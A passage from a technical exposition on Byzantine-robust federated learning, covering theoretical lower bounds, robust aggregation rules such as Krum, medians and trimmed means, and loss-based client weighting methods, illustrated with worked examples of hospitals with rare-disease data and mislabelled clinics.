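Flat clients can arise in ordinary settings. General clinics with almost no scans of a rare disease, for example, provide almost no evidence about the part of the model that recognises it. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are hospitals that treat the disease, 60 are clinics that never see it, and 20 are Byzantine. Honest clients outnumber Byzantine ones by 80 to 20 overall, but only 20 honest clients have data on the disease. Here $B^2$ is $60/20 = 3$, and the table gives no guarantee. An operator who relies on an honest majority therefore needs that majority among the clients with data relevant to each part of the task.

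### How close real methods can come

A lower bound may not be tight, so it matters whether any method comes near it. Researchers measure a robust aggregation rule by a coefficient $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's result and the average of the honest updates must be at most $\kappa$ times the spread of those updates, whichever $n-f$ clients are honest.

In the ten-client example, the seven clients that reported 0 might be the honest ones. Their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. If the 1s are honest instead, the squared error is $9/49$ and the spread is $12/49$, so $\kappa$ must be at least $3/4$. In general, $\kappa$ must be at least $f/(n-2f)$. Whenever $n-f$ clients agree perfectly, a rule of this kind returns their shared value, even if that means leaving out three honest specialist hospitals.

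Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with such a rule ends with an excess loss of at most

$$\frac{\kappa\,G^2}{2\mu\,(1-\kappa B^2)}$$

once it has run long enough, provided that $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With the smallest possible $\kappa$, this proviso is the same as being below the breakdown point, and the excess loss is exactly four times the lower bound. So the bound has the right form, but in 2023 the researchers knew of no rule with the smallest possible $\kappa$. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, have since described one with $\kappa = 2f/(n-3f)$. By the same arithmetic, its guarantee covers any share of Byzantine clients below $1/(3+2B^2)$. At $B^2 = 1$ that is a fifth of the clients, compared with a limit of a third for any method.

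A rule with a larger $\kappa$ can have a much weaker guarantee. Training aims for a gradient of zero, but Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that no analysis based on $\kappa$ alone can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and $B^2 = G = 1$, this expression is 0.5 for the smallest possible $\kappa$, which is $1/3$, and 4 for a rule with $\kappa = 0.8$.

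Ruan and colleagues also separated honest differences from noise. Clients usually compute gradients from small random batches of their data, which adds noise that makes honest clients look more different than they are. If each client instead sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, the lasting error from noise disappears but the error from honest differences remains.

The server also has to guess how many clients are corrupted. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when the guess $\hat f$ is wrong. Too low a guess can be disastrous. A rule that drops the two highest and two lowest of ten reports copes with two wild numbers, but if three clients report a million, one of those reports survives, and the average of the remaining six is at least 160,000 if the honest reports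 are near 0. Too high a guess costs accuracy, because $\kappa$ can't be lower than

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

Even if none of 100 clients is corrupted, a server that allows for 20 corrupted clients has a $\kappa$ of at least 0.25, and one that allows for 40 has at least 0.67. In the ten-client example, the true average is 0.3 if every client is honest, but a rule that allows for three corrupted clients must still output 0.

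### The copying client

A corrupted client may send nothing unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues describe one that copies an honest client's update. No test of a single update can pick out the copy, because an honest client would send the same update, but the copying changes how much weight each honest client gets.

Suppose seven of ten clients are honest, and six of them report 0 and one reports 1, so the honest average is about 0.14. If the other three copy the client that reported 1, the plain average of the ten reports rises to 0.4. If they copy a client that reported 0, it falls to 0.1. Counting identical reports only once doesn't help, because the server would also merge the six honest 0s and get 0.5.

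In a large neural network, two honest clients will almost never send exactly the same update (see the previous section), so a server may notice an exact copy. But it couldn't tell from the updates alone which client copied the other. If it marked clients down for sending merely similar updates, it would penalise honest clients that happen to have similar data.

Copying another client's update especially distorts agreement scores, because the copy scores as well as the original and raises the original's score by giving it a close neighbour. In 2020, Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them copying. When the honest clients had different digits, plain averaging reached 92.7 percent accuracy, while Krum, a robust rule that keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, reached 37.3 percent. When every client had the same mix of digits, Krum reached 90.4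 percent. Averaging the updates in random pairs before applying Krum raised the 37.3 percent to 53.2, and some other rules did much better.

### What the theorems leave open

The lower bounds show that, for any method, there is a worst-case problem on which it does badly, where the losses and clients are arranged to make the two scenarios as hard as possible to tell apart. They don't give the error to expect from a particular federation of hospitals, and they don't imply that a server can never detect a corrupted client. For example, if honest reports have to lie between 0 and 1, a server can easily spot a client that reports a million.

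The operator usually can't look up the relevant row of the table either, because $G$ and $B$ are rarely known. Both depend only on the honest clients' gradients, at every possible model, so the operator would have to know which clients are honest before measuring them. In the ten-client example, the operator would estimate the spread as 0 after assuming that the three 1s are corrupted, but as 0.24 after assuming that three of the 0s are.

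Theory gives an upper bound on $B$, but it is often too loose to be useful. Gaucher and colleagues cite the result that $B^2$ is at most $2(L/\mu - 1)$, where $L$ is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss. If $L$ is ten times $\mu$, $B^2$ could be as high as 18 and the breakdown point as low as 5 percent, though the true value of $B^2$ may be much lower. Allouah and colleagues used a heuristic to estimate $G$ and $B$ for a simple classifier on MNIST. In a separate test on least-squares regression, where they could compute the curvatures exactly, their guarantee followed the shape of the measured error. But once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the guaranteed limit on the loss was higher than the loss at the start of training, so it was of no practical use.

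The breakdown point has some experimental support. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest MNIST clients images of a single digit and added Byzantine clients one at a time. Four robust rules all failed once the Byzantine share went above a quarter, well below the one half that older theory allowed.

A later result seems to contradict the theorem. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) shorten the longest updates before applying a robust rule. They set the length limit each round from the updates themselves, so that the combined update is never longer than the longest honest one. They prove that this can bring the error below the 2023 bound when the Byzantine share is close to the breakdown point, and can raise the breakdown point towards one half. The proof assumes a limit on the honest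 clients' gradients at the start of training.

That assumption rules out the cases that made the error unlimited. In the example with flat clients, the first group's gradients at $\theta = 0$ have length $\alpha z$, so limiting the starting gradients also limits $z$. But the assumption doesn't remove the original ambiguity. No client in the ten-client example sends an extreme number, and the server is still off by at least 3/14 in one of the two cases.

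The gain in practice can still be large. In a test on CIFAR-10 with one Byzantine client among 17 and data split very unevenly between clients (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.075$), one robust rule reached 16 percent accuracy under the worst of five attacks, and 60 percent when the server shortened the longest updates before applying the rule. Training without any Byzantine client reached 70 percent. The worst-case guarantees for the two versions differ only by a constant factor, and the researchers conclude that such guarantees may miss much of what matters in practice, where training usually starts from a sensible model.

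The lower bound also vanishes when $G$ is zero. This happens if a single model fits every honest client's data perfectly, because all honest gradients are then zero at that model. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model despite Byzantine clients, as long as their share is small compared with $1/B^2$. They expect most large networks to be flexible enough to fit every honest client's data. But no single model can fit two honest clients that give the same input different labels, such as typists in two regions who continue the same sentence differently.

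Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, deal with such clients by giving each one its own final layer. The clients train the rest of the network together, and the server applies a robust rule only to that shared part. If one shared part suits every honest client, their updates to it come to agree as training proceeds. Toso and colleagues proved that the remaining error then shrinks with more rounds and more data per client, and that honest differences leave no permanent error. The proof also requires $\kappa$ to be small enough, each client to have enough data, and each client to fit its final layer exactly in every round. The approach suits hospitals that each want a model for their own patients. A new hospital would have to train its own final layer before using the result.

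### Assumptions behind the scores

A server can do better than the worst case if it has more information about its clients, and each family of proxy scores depends on a different kind of information.

Agreement scores depend on most clients being honest and on honest clients differing only to a limited degree. If the server in the ten-client example knew that honest clients never differ by more than 0.5, it could conclude that the seven that reported 0 are honest and that the answer is 0. But if it assumed this limit and was wrong, it would throw out three specialist hospitals. *ProDiGy* (2025) scores clients partly by how close their updates are to one another, and notes that Byzantine updates become harder to tell from honest ones as honest clients differ more.

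Scores based on trusted data compare clients with a reference held by the server instead of with the majority. Suppose the server has ten trusted records drawn from the same mix as the honest clients' data. If the honest average is 0, all ten will be 0. If it is 3/7, the chance that all ten are 0 is only $(4/7)^{10}$, or about 0.4 percent, so the server can nearly always tell the two cases apart. But if the ten records all come from general clinics, they will be 0 in both cases, and the server will wrongly conclude that honest specialists are corrupted. Ruan and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis because a server often has no clean dataset. Chen and colleagues add that data representative enough to be useful may be similar enough to the clients' own to raise privacy concerns.

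Knowing what kind of corruption to expect also helps. If the only possible fault is a sensor that sticks at 1, every 0 is genuine. The honest average then lies between 0 and 0.3, and the server's worst error falls from 0.21 to 0.15. In training, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that data poisoning harms a model's performance on new data less than Byzantine failures do. When label poisoning is the only threat and clients' data differ enough, even plain averaging has an error of the lowest possible order, according to *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024).

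A high loss suggests wrong labels only if wrong labels produce a higher loss than rare but correct ones, and only if the client reports its loss truthfully.

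## Scoring clients by their loss

Suppose the shared model sorts eye scans into healthy and diseased, and two clients each report an average loss of 0.98. Client C is the specialist eye hospital. Sixty percent of its scans show healthy eyes, and the model gives each of them a 90 percent chance of being healthy, for a loss of 0.105 per scan. The rest show a rare disease that the model can't yet recognise. The model gives these scans a 90 percent chance of being healthy too, so the correct label gets 10 percent and the loss is 2.303 per scan.

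Client D is a clinic where every eye is healthy, but a software fault has labelled 40 percent of the scans "diseased". The model gives every scan a 90 percent chance of being healthy, so D's correct labels have a loss of 0.105 and its wrong ones a loss of 2.303. D's average loss is therefore the same as C's. The loss measures only the mismatch between prediction and label, so it is high both for C's diseased scans, which the model gets wrong, and for D's mislabelled scans, which it gets right.

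*FedPCA* (2025) reports that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses than clients with common data. Some proposed methods give high-loss clients more weight, which risks amplifying errors, while others give them less, which risks losing the rare data.

### Who computes the loss

A server can use three kinds of loss signal from the clients' own data:

- **The loss before local training.** The client tests the model it has just received, which shows how well the shared model fits its data.
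- **The loss after or during local training.** This shows how well the client's own version fits. Training produces the figure anyway, so it costs almost nothing.
- **The trend.** The server stores either figure and compares it from round to round, which works only if the same clients keep coming back.

The client computes the loss in every case, and the server only stores and compares the reports. (A later section covers losses that the server measures on its own data.) The reports may be old. In *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2021), each selected client measures its loss before training. For clients that don't take part in a round, the server uses the last loss they reported.

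### Methods that favour high-loss clients

Since the server often doesn't know what mix of cases the finished model will meet, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, prepare for the worst mix. If $L_k(w)$ is client $k$'s loss under model $w$, they look for the model that solves

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w),$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are shares that add up to one. If any shares are allowed, the worst mix puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still treats the mix as unknown.

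Mohri and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two clients that hold the same input. The first always labels it 1, and the second labels it 1 half the time and 0 half the time. A model trained on both equally gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and the second client's loss is 0.84. The agnostic method gives label 1 a probability of 1/2, which lowers the worst loss to 0.69. This is an improvement if the second client labelled its data honestly. But if that client chose its labels at random, the method has trained the model to fit noise.

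Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, offer a milder version called q-FFL. It minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, L_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is usually client $k$'s share of the examples. Differentiating this gives each client's gradient the weight $p_k L_k^q$. At $q=0$ the loss makes no difference to the weight, and as $q$ grows the method approaches the agnostic one. In their 2019 experiments, q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy between clients by 45 percent on average without lowering the overall average.

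In some versions of q-FFL, each client multiplies its update by $L_k^q$ before sending it. *FUSE* (2026), which studies how to protect q-FFL from Byzantine clients, points out that the server then receives only the product. With $q=1$, a message of length 10 could come from an honest update of length 5 and a loss of 2, or from an update of length 10 and a loss of 1.

High-loss clients can also speed up training, because the model has more to learn from them. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, use the loss to decide which clients train at all. Their method, power-of-choice, has three steps:

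1. The server picks $d$ candidates at random, with more chance for clients with more data.
2. The candidates test the shared model on their own data and report the loss.
3. The $m$ candidates with the highest losses train in that round.

When $d=m$, this is ordinary random selection. A 2020 test used clothing pictures and 100 clients, with three trained per round and Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.3$. Choosing the three from six candidates gave 76.5 percent accuracy, compared with 64.9 percent for random selection, and reached 60 percent accuracy in 89 rounds instead of 234. Larger values of $d$ did worse in this test. Cho and colleagues also proved that favouring high-loss clients can leave a permanent error when clients differ. They left robustness to bad clients for future work.

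To reduce computation, a candidate can estimate its loss from one small batch, or the server can reuse the average loss from the client's latest training. Both shortcuts did about as well as the full method in this test.

### Methods that discount high-loss clients

Li, Ngai and colleagues use the same information in the opposite way. Their method, ARFL, chooses client weights $a_k$ that add up to one and minimise

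$$\sum_k a_k L_k + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{n_k}.$$

The first term favours clients with low losses, and the second keeps the weight from piling up on a few of them. Here $\lambda$ is a single number that sets the balance between the two. The solution is

$$a_k = \frac{n_k}{n_P}\,\max\!\left\{0,\; 1 + \frac{n_P\,(\bar L_P - L_k)}{\lambda}\right\},$$

where $P$ is a group of the lowest-loss clients, $n_P$ is their total number of examples and $\bar L_P$ is their average loss. The group is as large as it can be while its highest-loss member still gets some weight. A very large $\lambda$ gives the FedAvg weights, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the client with the lowest loss gets all the weight.

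In experiments on CIFAR-10, all 100 clients had the same mix of classes, and half of them had randomly shuffled labels. ARFL reached 69.7 percent accuracy and FedAvg 47.0 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for FedAvg with clean data. When the corrupted clients had noisy images instead, ARFL had no advantage over FedAvg, which the noise hardly affected.

Honest clients whose data differ are a harder test for ARFL. In a smaller experiment with ten clients and Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$, it reduced the weights of all three clients with shuffled labels to zero within 350 rounds, while the honest clients kept some weight. But in the 100-client setting, training became less steady as the differences between honest clients' data increased. Li, Ngai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can give less weight to an honest client whose data are hard to learn.

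### One round with four clients

Now add two general clinics, A and B, whose scans are all healthy and correctly labelled. Each has a loss of 0.105. If all four clients have 100 examples, they get the following shares of the weight:

| Method | Clinic A | Clinic B | C: rare disease | D: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| Power-of-choice, two of four | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
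| ARFL, $\lambda=400$ | 36% | 36% | 14% | 14% |
| ARFL, $\lambda=100$ | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The agnostic method's worst mix would also give no weight to A and B, and could divide the weight between C and D in any way. No method in the table treats C and D differently, and no other choice of $q$ or $\lambda$ would change that, because the two clients have the same loss and the same number of examples.

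A dishonest client can gain more weight by misreporting its loss. If D reports a loss of 0 to ARFL with $\lambda=100$, its share of the weight rises from nothing to 40 percent, and the eye hospital still gets nothing. At $\lambda=10$, D would get all the weight. Li, Ngai and colleagues warn of this and assume that clients report honestly. Under q-FFL, D would benefit from overstating its loss instead, and a claimed loss of 10 would give it 89 percent of the weight.

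An earlier method called FedASL gives more weight to clients whose reported losses are near the median, so extreme losses in either direction count less. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) reports a test in which this method failed once most clients were unreliable. When three of the five clients were unreliable, those three got a weight of 0.31 each and the other two got 0.04 each, because most of the losses near the median came from unreliable clients.

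Another approach is to discount individual examples instead of whole clients. In a toy test with two clients, *FedTilt* (2025) suppressed outlying examples while keeping accuracy similar for both clients. But cases of a rare disease may also look like outliers among a client's own examples.

Clients can also reweight their examples before computing the loss, as if they all had the same mix of labels, a method Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) use in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*. This makes honest updates more alike if each class looks much the same at every client. Reweighting doesn't separate the losses of C and D, because both have 60 percent "healthy" labels and 40 percent "diseased" ones. If the common mix had 1 percent "diseased", both losses would fall to 0.13. The common mix may also come from figures that clients report and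 can falsify, although Erbani and colleagues found that false figures had limited influence.

### Whether losses separate over time

A client's loss in a single round may be misleading. Whether bad data become detectable as training goes on depends on the kind of error and on which loss the server tracks.

If a client has ten equally common classes and wholly random labels, nothing in an image helps to predict its label. The lowest expected loss on fresh examples is then $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, which a model reaches by giving every class a probability of one tenth. If the client instead mislabels 60 percent of its images at random, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the minimum is about 1.99. But a large network can memorise its training set, even with random labels, so its loss on those examples can fall almost to zero.

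A model can learn consistent errors, such as swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, so its local loss will also fall on fresh examples with the same swap.

| Client's data | Loss after local training, same examples | Loss after local training, fresh examples | Shared model's loss before local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but correct | Can become low | Can become low | High until the shared model learns the rare cases |
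| Random labels, ten classes | Can approach 0 | 2.30 or more | 2.30 or more |
| Swapped labels | Can become low | Can become low | High while the shared model follows the correct labels |

A falling local loss therefore doesn't prove that a client's data is clean. If the client honestly reported its loss on fresh examples, that would expose random labels but not swapped ones. A loss that stays high doesn't prove that labels are wrong either, since correctly labelled data can be unpredictable, like the recovery times in the earlier example with two datasets. *FedRG* (2026) similarly criticises methods that keep low-loss examples and discard the rest, because models eventually memorise wrong labels, while correct but difficult examples often keep a high loss.

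The shared model's loss before local training is more informative about swapped labels, because the loss on mislabelled scans can rise as the model improves. When the model goes from 90 to 99 percent sure that a healthy eye is healthy, its loss on a scan that D has mislabelled rises from 2.30 to 4.61. The eye hospital's loss should fall as the model learns the disease. But if the server has already cut the hospital's weight to zero, the model may never learn it. The hospital's loss then stays high or rises like D's, so the server's decision seems correct.

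This may be why experiments disagree. *FedPCA* found similar loss trends for clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels. *Empowering Clients* (Talukder, Rana and colleagues, 2025) compared clients with bad data and clients with very rare data on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. The two groups had similar losses early in training, but the clients with bad data later had clearly higher losses.

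### Flagging unusual changes in loss

Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, built a detector, FL-LTD, that relies on reported losses alone. For client $k$'s reported training loss $\ell_k^t$ in round $t$, the server computes the relative change

$$c_k^t = \frac{|\ell_k^t - \ell_k^{t-1}|}{\ell_k^{t-1} + \epsilon},$$

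where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The server flags the client if the change is above an upper threshold. It also flags the client if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which might indicate a free-rider. A flagged client keeps a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds and then recovers it if nothing else looks wrong.

The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a loss that falls from 1.0 to 0.4 looks as suspicious as one that rises from 1.0 to 1.6. An honest hospital whose loss stays at 0.98 could be flagged as a free-rider. A dishonest client that reports a 10 percent fall every round will pass if 10 percent lies between the thresholds, whatever its data are like.

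The test used MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds. The clients had different mixes of digits. FL-LTD finished with an accuracy of 0.84 and FedAvg with 0.41. But the malicious client attacked by altering the loss it reported, and FedAvg doesn't use reported losses, so the false reports alone can't have lowered its accuracy. The paper doesn't identify another cause. The 43-point difference is therefore weak evidence that watching losses protects a model.

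### Combining the loss with the size of the update

Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, add a second signal. Their method is meant for hospitals that train a model to identify kidney stones from images. Each hospital tests the shared model on its own validation images before training and reports the loss, $E_k$. The server then measures $D_k$, the distance between the hospital's trained model and the shared one, which is the norm of its update. The trust score is

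$$T_k = \frac{1}{E_k D_k + \epsilon},$$

and each client's weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

The formula gives less weight to clients with a high loss or a large update. Most of the paper's description agrees, but one sentence mistakenly associates high trust scores with reduced weight. The paper's own example matches the formula, giving a client with a loss of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8 about 1.5 times the weight of a client with a loss of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6.

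If all four clients in the earlier example sent updates of length 1, A and B would get 45 percent each, and C and D 5 percent each, the reverse of their q-FFL shares. A specialist hospital's share may well shrink further, because unusual data can produce both a high loss and a large update.

The paper is also inconsistent about who computes the distance. In the text, clients send it along with the loss, but in the algorithm, the server computes it. Having the server compute it is safer, but a client can still misreport its loss. With the paper's setting of $\epsilon = 0.001$, a client that reports a loss of 0 gets a score of 1,000, while the two clients in the paper's example get about 5 and 3. If all three were combined, the client reporting 0 would get 99 percent of the weight. A free-rider that reported its loss honestly but returned the shared model unchanged would get the same weight,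 since its distance would be 0.

In the main experiments, ten simulated clients trained for ten rounds on kidney-stone images, and the corrupted clients' images had faults such as blur and noise. These are the average accuracies over seven sets of images:

| Setting | FedAgain | FedAvg | Median of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class mix, 30% corrupted | 72.7% | 69.6% | 74.7% |
| Same class mix, 40% corrupted, worse faults | 72.9% | 68.1% | 75.1% |
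| Specialised clients, 30% corrupted | 75.0% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| Dirichlet $\alpha=0.5$, 30% corrupted | 71.8% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

FedAgain beat FedAvg in three of these settings, but taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter beat both in all three. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues object that the median method requires the number of Byzantine clients in advance, but an ordinary median doesn't. In the last two settings, accuracy also varied by 7 to 15 points between the sets of images, far more than the averages differ. The experiments don't test the loss without the distance, so they don't show how much the reported loss contributes.

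### Clients that screen themselves

FedSRC, a method by Talukder and colleagues, leaves the decision to the clients, so those with bad data can skip training and the server can't build up a profile of each client.

1. Clients that train report their training losses through a protocol that hides which client sent which loss.
2. The server sets a general cutoff $\phi$ for the next round, equal to the median loss plus a multiple of the spread.
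3. Each client tests the new shared model on its own data and compares the loss with a personal cutoff.
4. Clients above their cutoff sit out the round.

The personal cutoff is

$$\Phi_k = \phi\,(1 - \beta H_k).$$

$H_k$ is higher when a client has fewer classes or a less even mix of them, and $\beta$ sets how much $H_k$ affects the loss limit for training. The adjustment makes it harder for clients with unusual data to take part, although Talukder and colleagues intend the opposite. With $\phi = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a client with $H_k = 0$ can train if its loss is at most 1, while a client with $H_k = 0.8$ needs a loss of at most 0.6.

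Talukder and colleagues observed that clients with bad data but few classes can have lower losses than good clients with many classes, so a single cutoff would admit some bad clients. This is a reason for the stricter cutoff. But they also report that raising $\beta$ to 0.9 admitted more bad clients, which contradicts the formula, so it is unclear which version their experiments tested.

With 30 percent bad clients, FedSRC reached 78.0 percent accuracy on FEMNIST, compared with 74.9 percent for FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 with uneven classes, the figures were 56.8 and 55.2 percent. Clients saved up to 55 percent of their computation and 30 percent of their communication when many clients were bad. However, the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that 70 percent of clients took part, which matched the true share of good clients, and a real operator wouldn't know that share.

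FedSRC can let excluded clients take part occasionally, for example 10 percent of the time, so that honest specialists aren't shut out for good. This gives the model some chance to learn the eye hospital's rare disease, but it also lets mislabelled clients back in. The method relies on clients to follow the rules, and a malicious client can skip the test and send its update anyway. Talukder and colleagues therefore suggest combining FedSRC with defences on the server.

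## Scoring clients by agreement with one another

The server computes agreement scores from the updates it receives, rather than from losses that clients could misreport. It compares each update with those from the other clients, so a good score means only that the update resembles the rest.

### Distances, medians and cosines

Suppose $n$ clients send updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, and the server expects at most $f$ of them to be corrupted. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum, which gives each client the score

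$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_k$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_k$. A client with many close neighbours gets a low score, and the server uses the single update with the lowest one. A variant called Multi-Krum removes the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. Krum ignores each client's most distant neighbours because a few remote updates could otherwise change everyone's score.

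The server computes the coordinate-wise median by taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter. To compute the trimmed mean, it drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

Both rules miss errors that are small in each parameter but large in total. If an update is off by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, no single parameter looks unusual, but the update is a distance of 10 from the correct one. The median can also discard what specialized clients have learned. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing from any of them.

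The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates,

$$\arg\min_v \sum_k \lVert v - \Delta_k \rVert,$$

which for these three clients is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). There is no general formula for it, so the server approximates it in repeated steps.

The medians and the trimmed mean give the server a centre, $m$, but no scores. The server can then score each client by its distance from $m$, or by the cosine similarity

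$$c_k = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot m}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}.$$

A later section covers the same score with an update that the server computes from its own data in place of $m$.

### An example with ten updates

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, one that matters for common eye diseases and one that matters for a rare disease. Six general clinics send the update (1, 0) and two specialist eye hospitals send (0, 1). All eight are honest, and their average update is (0.75, 0.25). A ninth client has reversed labels and sends (−1, 0). A tenth sends (0.8, −0.6), which improves the model on common diseases but makes it worse on the rare one.

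Six of the ten values for the first parameter are 1, and seven of the ten values for the second are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (1, 0). The geometric median is also (1, 0), because more than half of the updates lie at that point. With $f=2$, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to the six nearest other updates.

| Client | Update | Krum score (lower is better) | Cosine to the median (higher is better) |
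|---|---|---|---|
| General clinics (six) | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Harms the rare class | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Eye hospitals (two) | (0, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Reversed labels | (−1, 0) | 19.6 | −1 |

The harmful client ranks above the eye hospitals on both scores. Multi-Krum removes the client with reversed labels and one of the two eye hospitals, but keeps the harmful client. Krum uses the update (1, 0), and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end gives (0.8, 0). Both leave the second parameter unchanged, as the two medians do, so the model doesn't learn the rare disease.

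Weighting clients by their cosine is worse. If negative cosines count as zero, the hospitals get no weight, the harmful client gets 12 percent, and the combined update is (0.98, −0.07). The model then gets worse at recognizing the rare disease, even though two of the eight honest clients sent updates that would improve this.

Plain averaging gives (0.58, 0.14), closer to the honest average than any of these results, but a single client can ruin it. If the client with reversed labels sent (−100, 0), the average would become (−9.32, 0.14), while the median would stay at (1, 0).

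### What the rules assume about the honest majority

Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2 < n$, so it covers at most three corrupted clients out of ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes an adapted version that covers any $f$ below $n/2$, or up to four out of ten. The two medians also require that fewer than half of the clients are corrupted. For the trimmed mean, $b$ must be at least the number of corrupted clients.

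An honest majority isn't enough, because its members also have to agree. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues treats honest updates as independent draws from one distribution, as if every client held a random sample of the same pool of data. It also limits how far they may scatter. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\rho$ the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest update from it, the proof requires

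$$\eta\,\rho < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}.$$

For ten clients and $f=2$, $\eta$ is 6, so the gradient must be more than six times as long as the scatter. In the example, the average honest update has length 0.79 and the honest updates scatter around it by 0.61, a ratio of 1.3. Larger batches would reduce only the part of the scatter that comes from noise.

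### Failure with no corrupted clients

These rules can do damage even when there is nobody to defend against. In 2020 Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 20 clients, all of them honest. They made the data imbalanced, so that each digit had only a fraction as many examples as the one before. These were the accuracies, in percent:

| Rule | Clients with the same class mix | Clients with different class mixes |
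|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |

When the clients differed, averaging lost almost nothing, while the three robust rules lost between 8 and 17 points. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

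A smaller example shows the cause. If six clients send 1 and five send −1, the average is 0.09, but Krum and both medians return 1. No single client represents the whole group, so a rule designed to find a representative client ignores almost half of them. If one of the six switches to −1, the result changes from 1 to −1.

Theoretical results support this. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, calculated the error coefficient $\kappa$ for each rule. The lowest possible $\kappa$ is $r = f/(n-2f)$. Ignoring constant factors, $\kappa$ is $1+r$ for Krum, $(1+r)^2$ for the two medians and $r(1+r)$ for the trimmed mean. If the server allows for no corrupted clients, $r$ is zero and the trimmed mean is the average, with no error. Krum and the medians still have a coefficient of about 1, so their squared error can be as large as the spread among honest clients.

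The problem persists in newer tests. In 2025 Tripathi and colleagues compared nine rules on CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet $\alpha=0.1$, measuring accuracy averaged over all rounds of training. Krum scored 26.8 percent with no attack and between 26.4 and 27.8 percent under six different attacks. The geometric median scored 57.8 percent with no attack. Using one client's update per round evidently lowered Krum's accuracy far more than the attacks did.

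### Bucketing, centred clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing generalizes the random pairing described earlier. The server averages the updates in random groups of $s$, then applies a robust rule to the averages. The averaging cuts the expected squared distance between two honest inputs to the rule by a factor of $s$. In the test without corrupted clients, groups of two raised accuracy from 89.90 to 93.27 percent for Krum, from 80.36 to 95.59 percent for the coordinate-wise median, and from 82.60 to 97.34 percent for the geometric median.

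One corrupted client, however, contaminates its whole group. If 20 percent of clients are corrupted and the groups are pairs, up to 40 percent of the averages may be bad. That is within the limit of one half that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for the medians with bucketing, but above their limit of one quarter for Krum. Each score also now applies to a group, so a bad score no longer identifies a single client.

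The result also depends on how the server randomly pairs the updates. For the ten updates above, one pairing gives a median of (0.5, 0) and another gives (1, 0). The second coordinate is 0 in every pairing, because at most two of the five pairs can contain an eye hospital.

Centred clipping keeps every client but limits its pull. The server starts from a guess $v$ for the average, such as the previous round's result, and computes

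$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v\rVert}\right).$$

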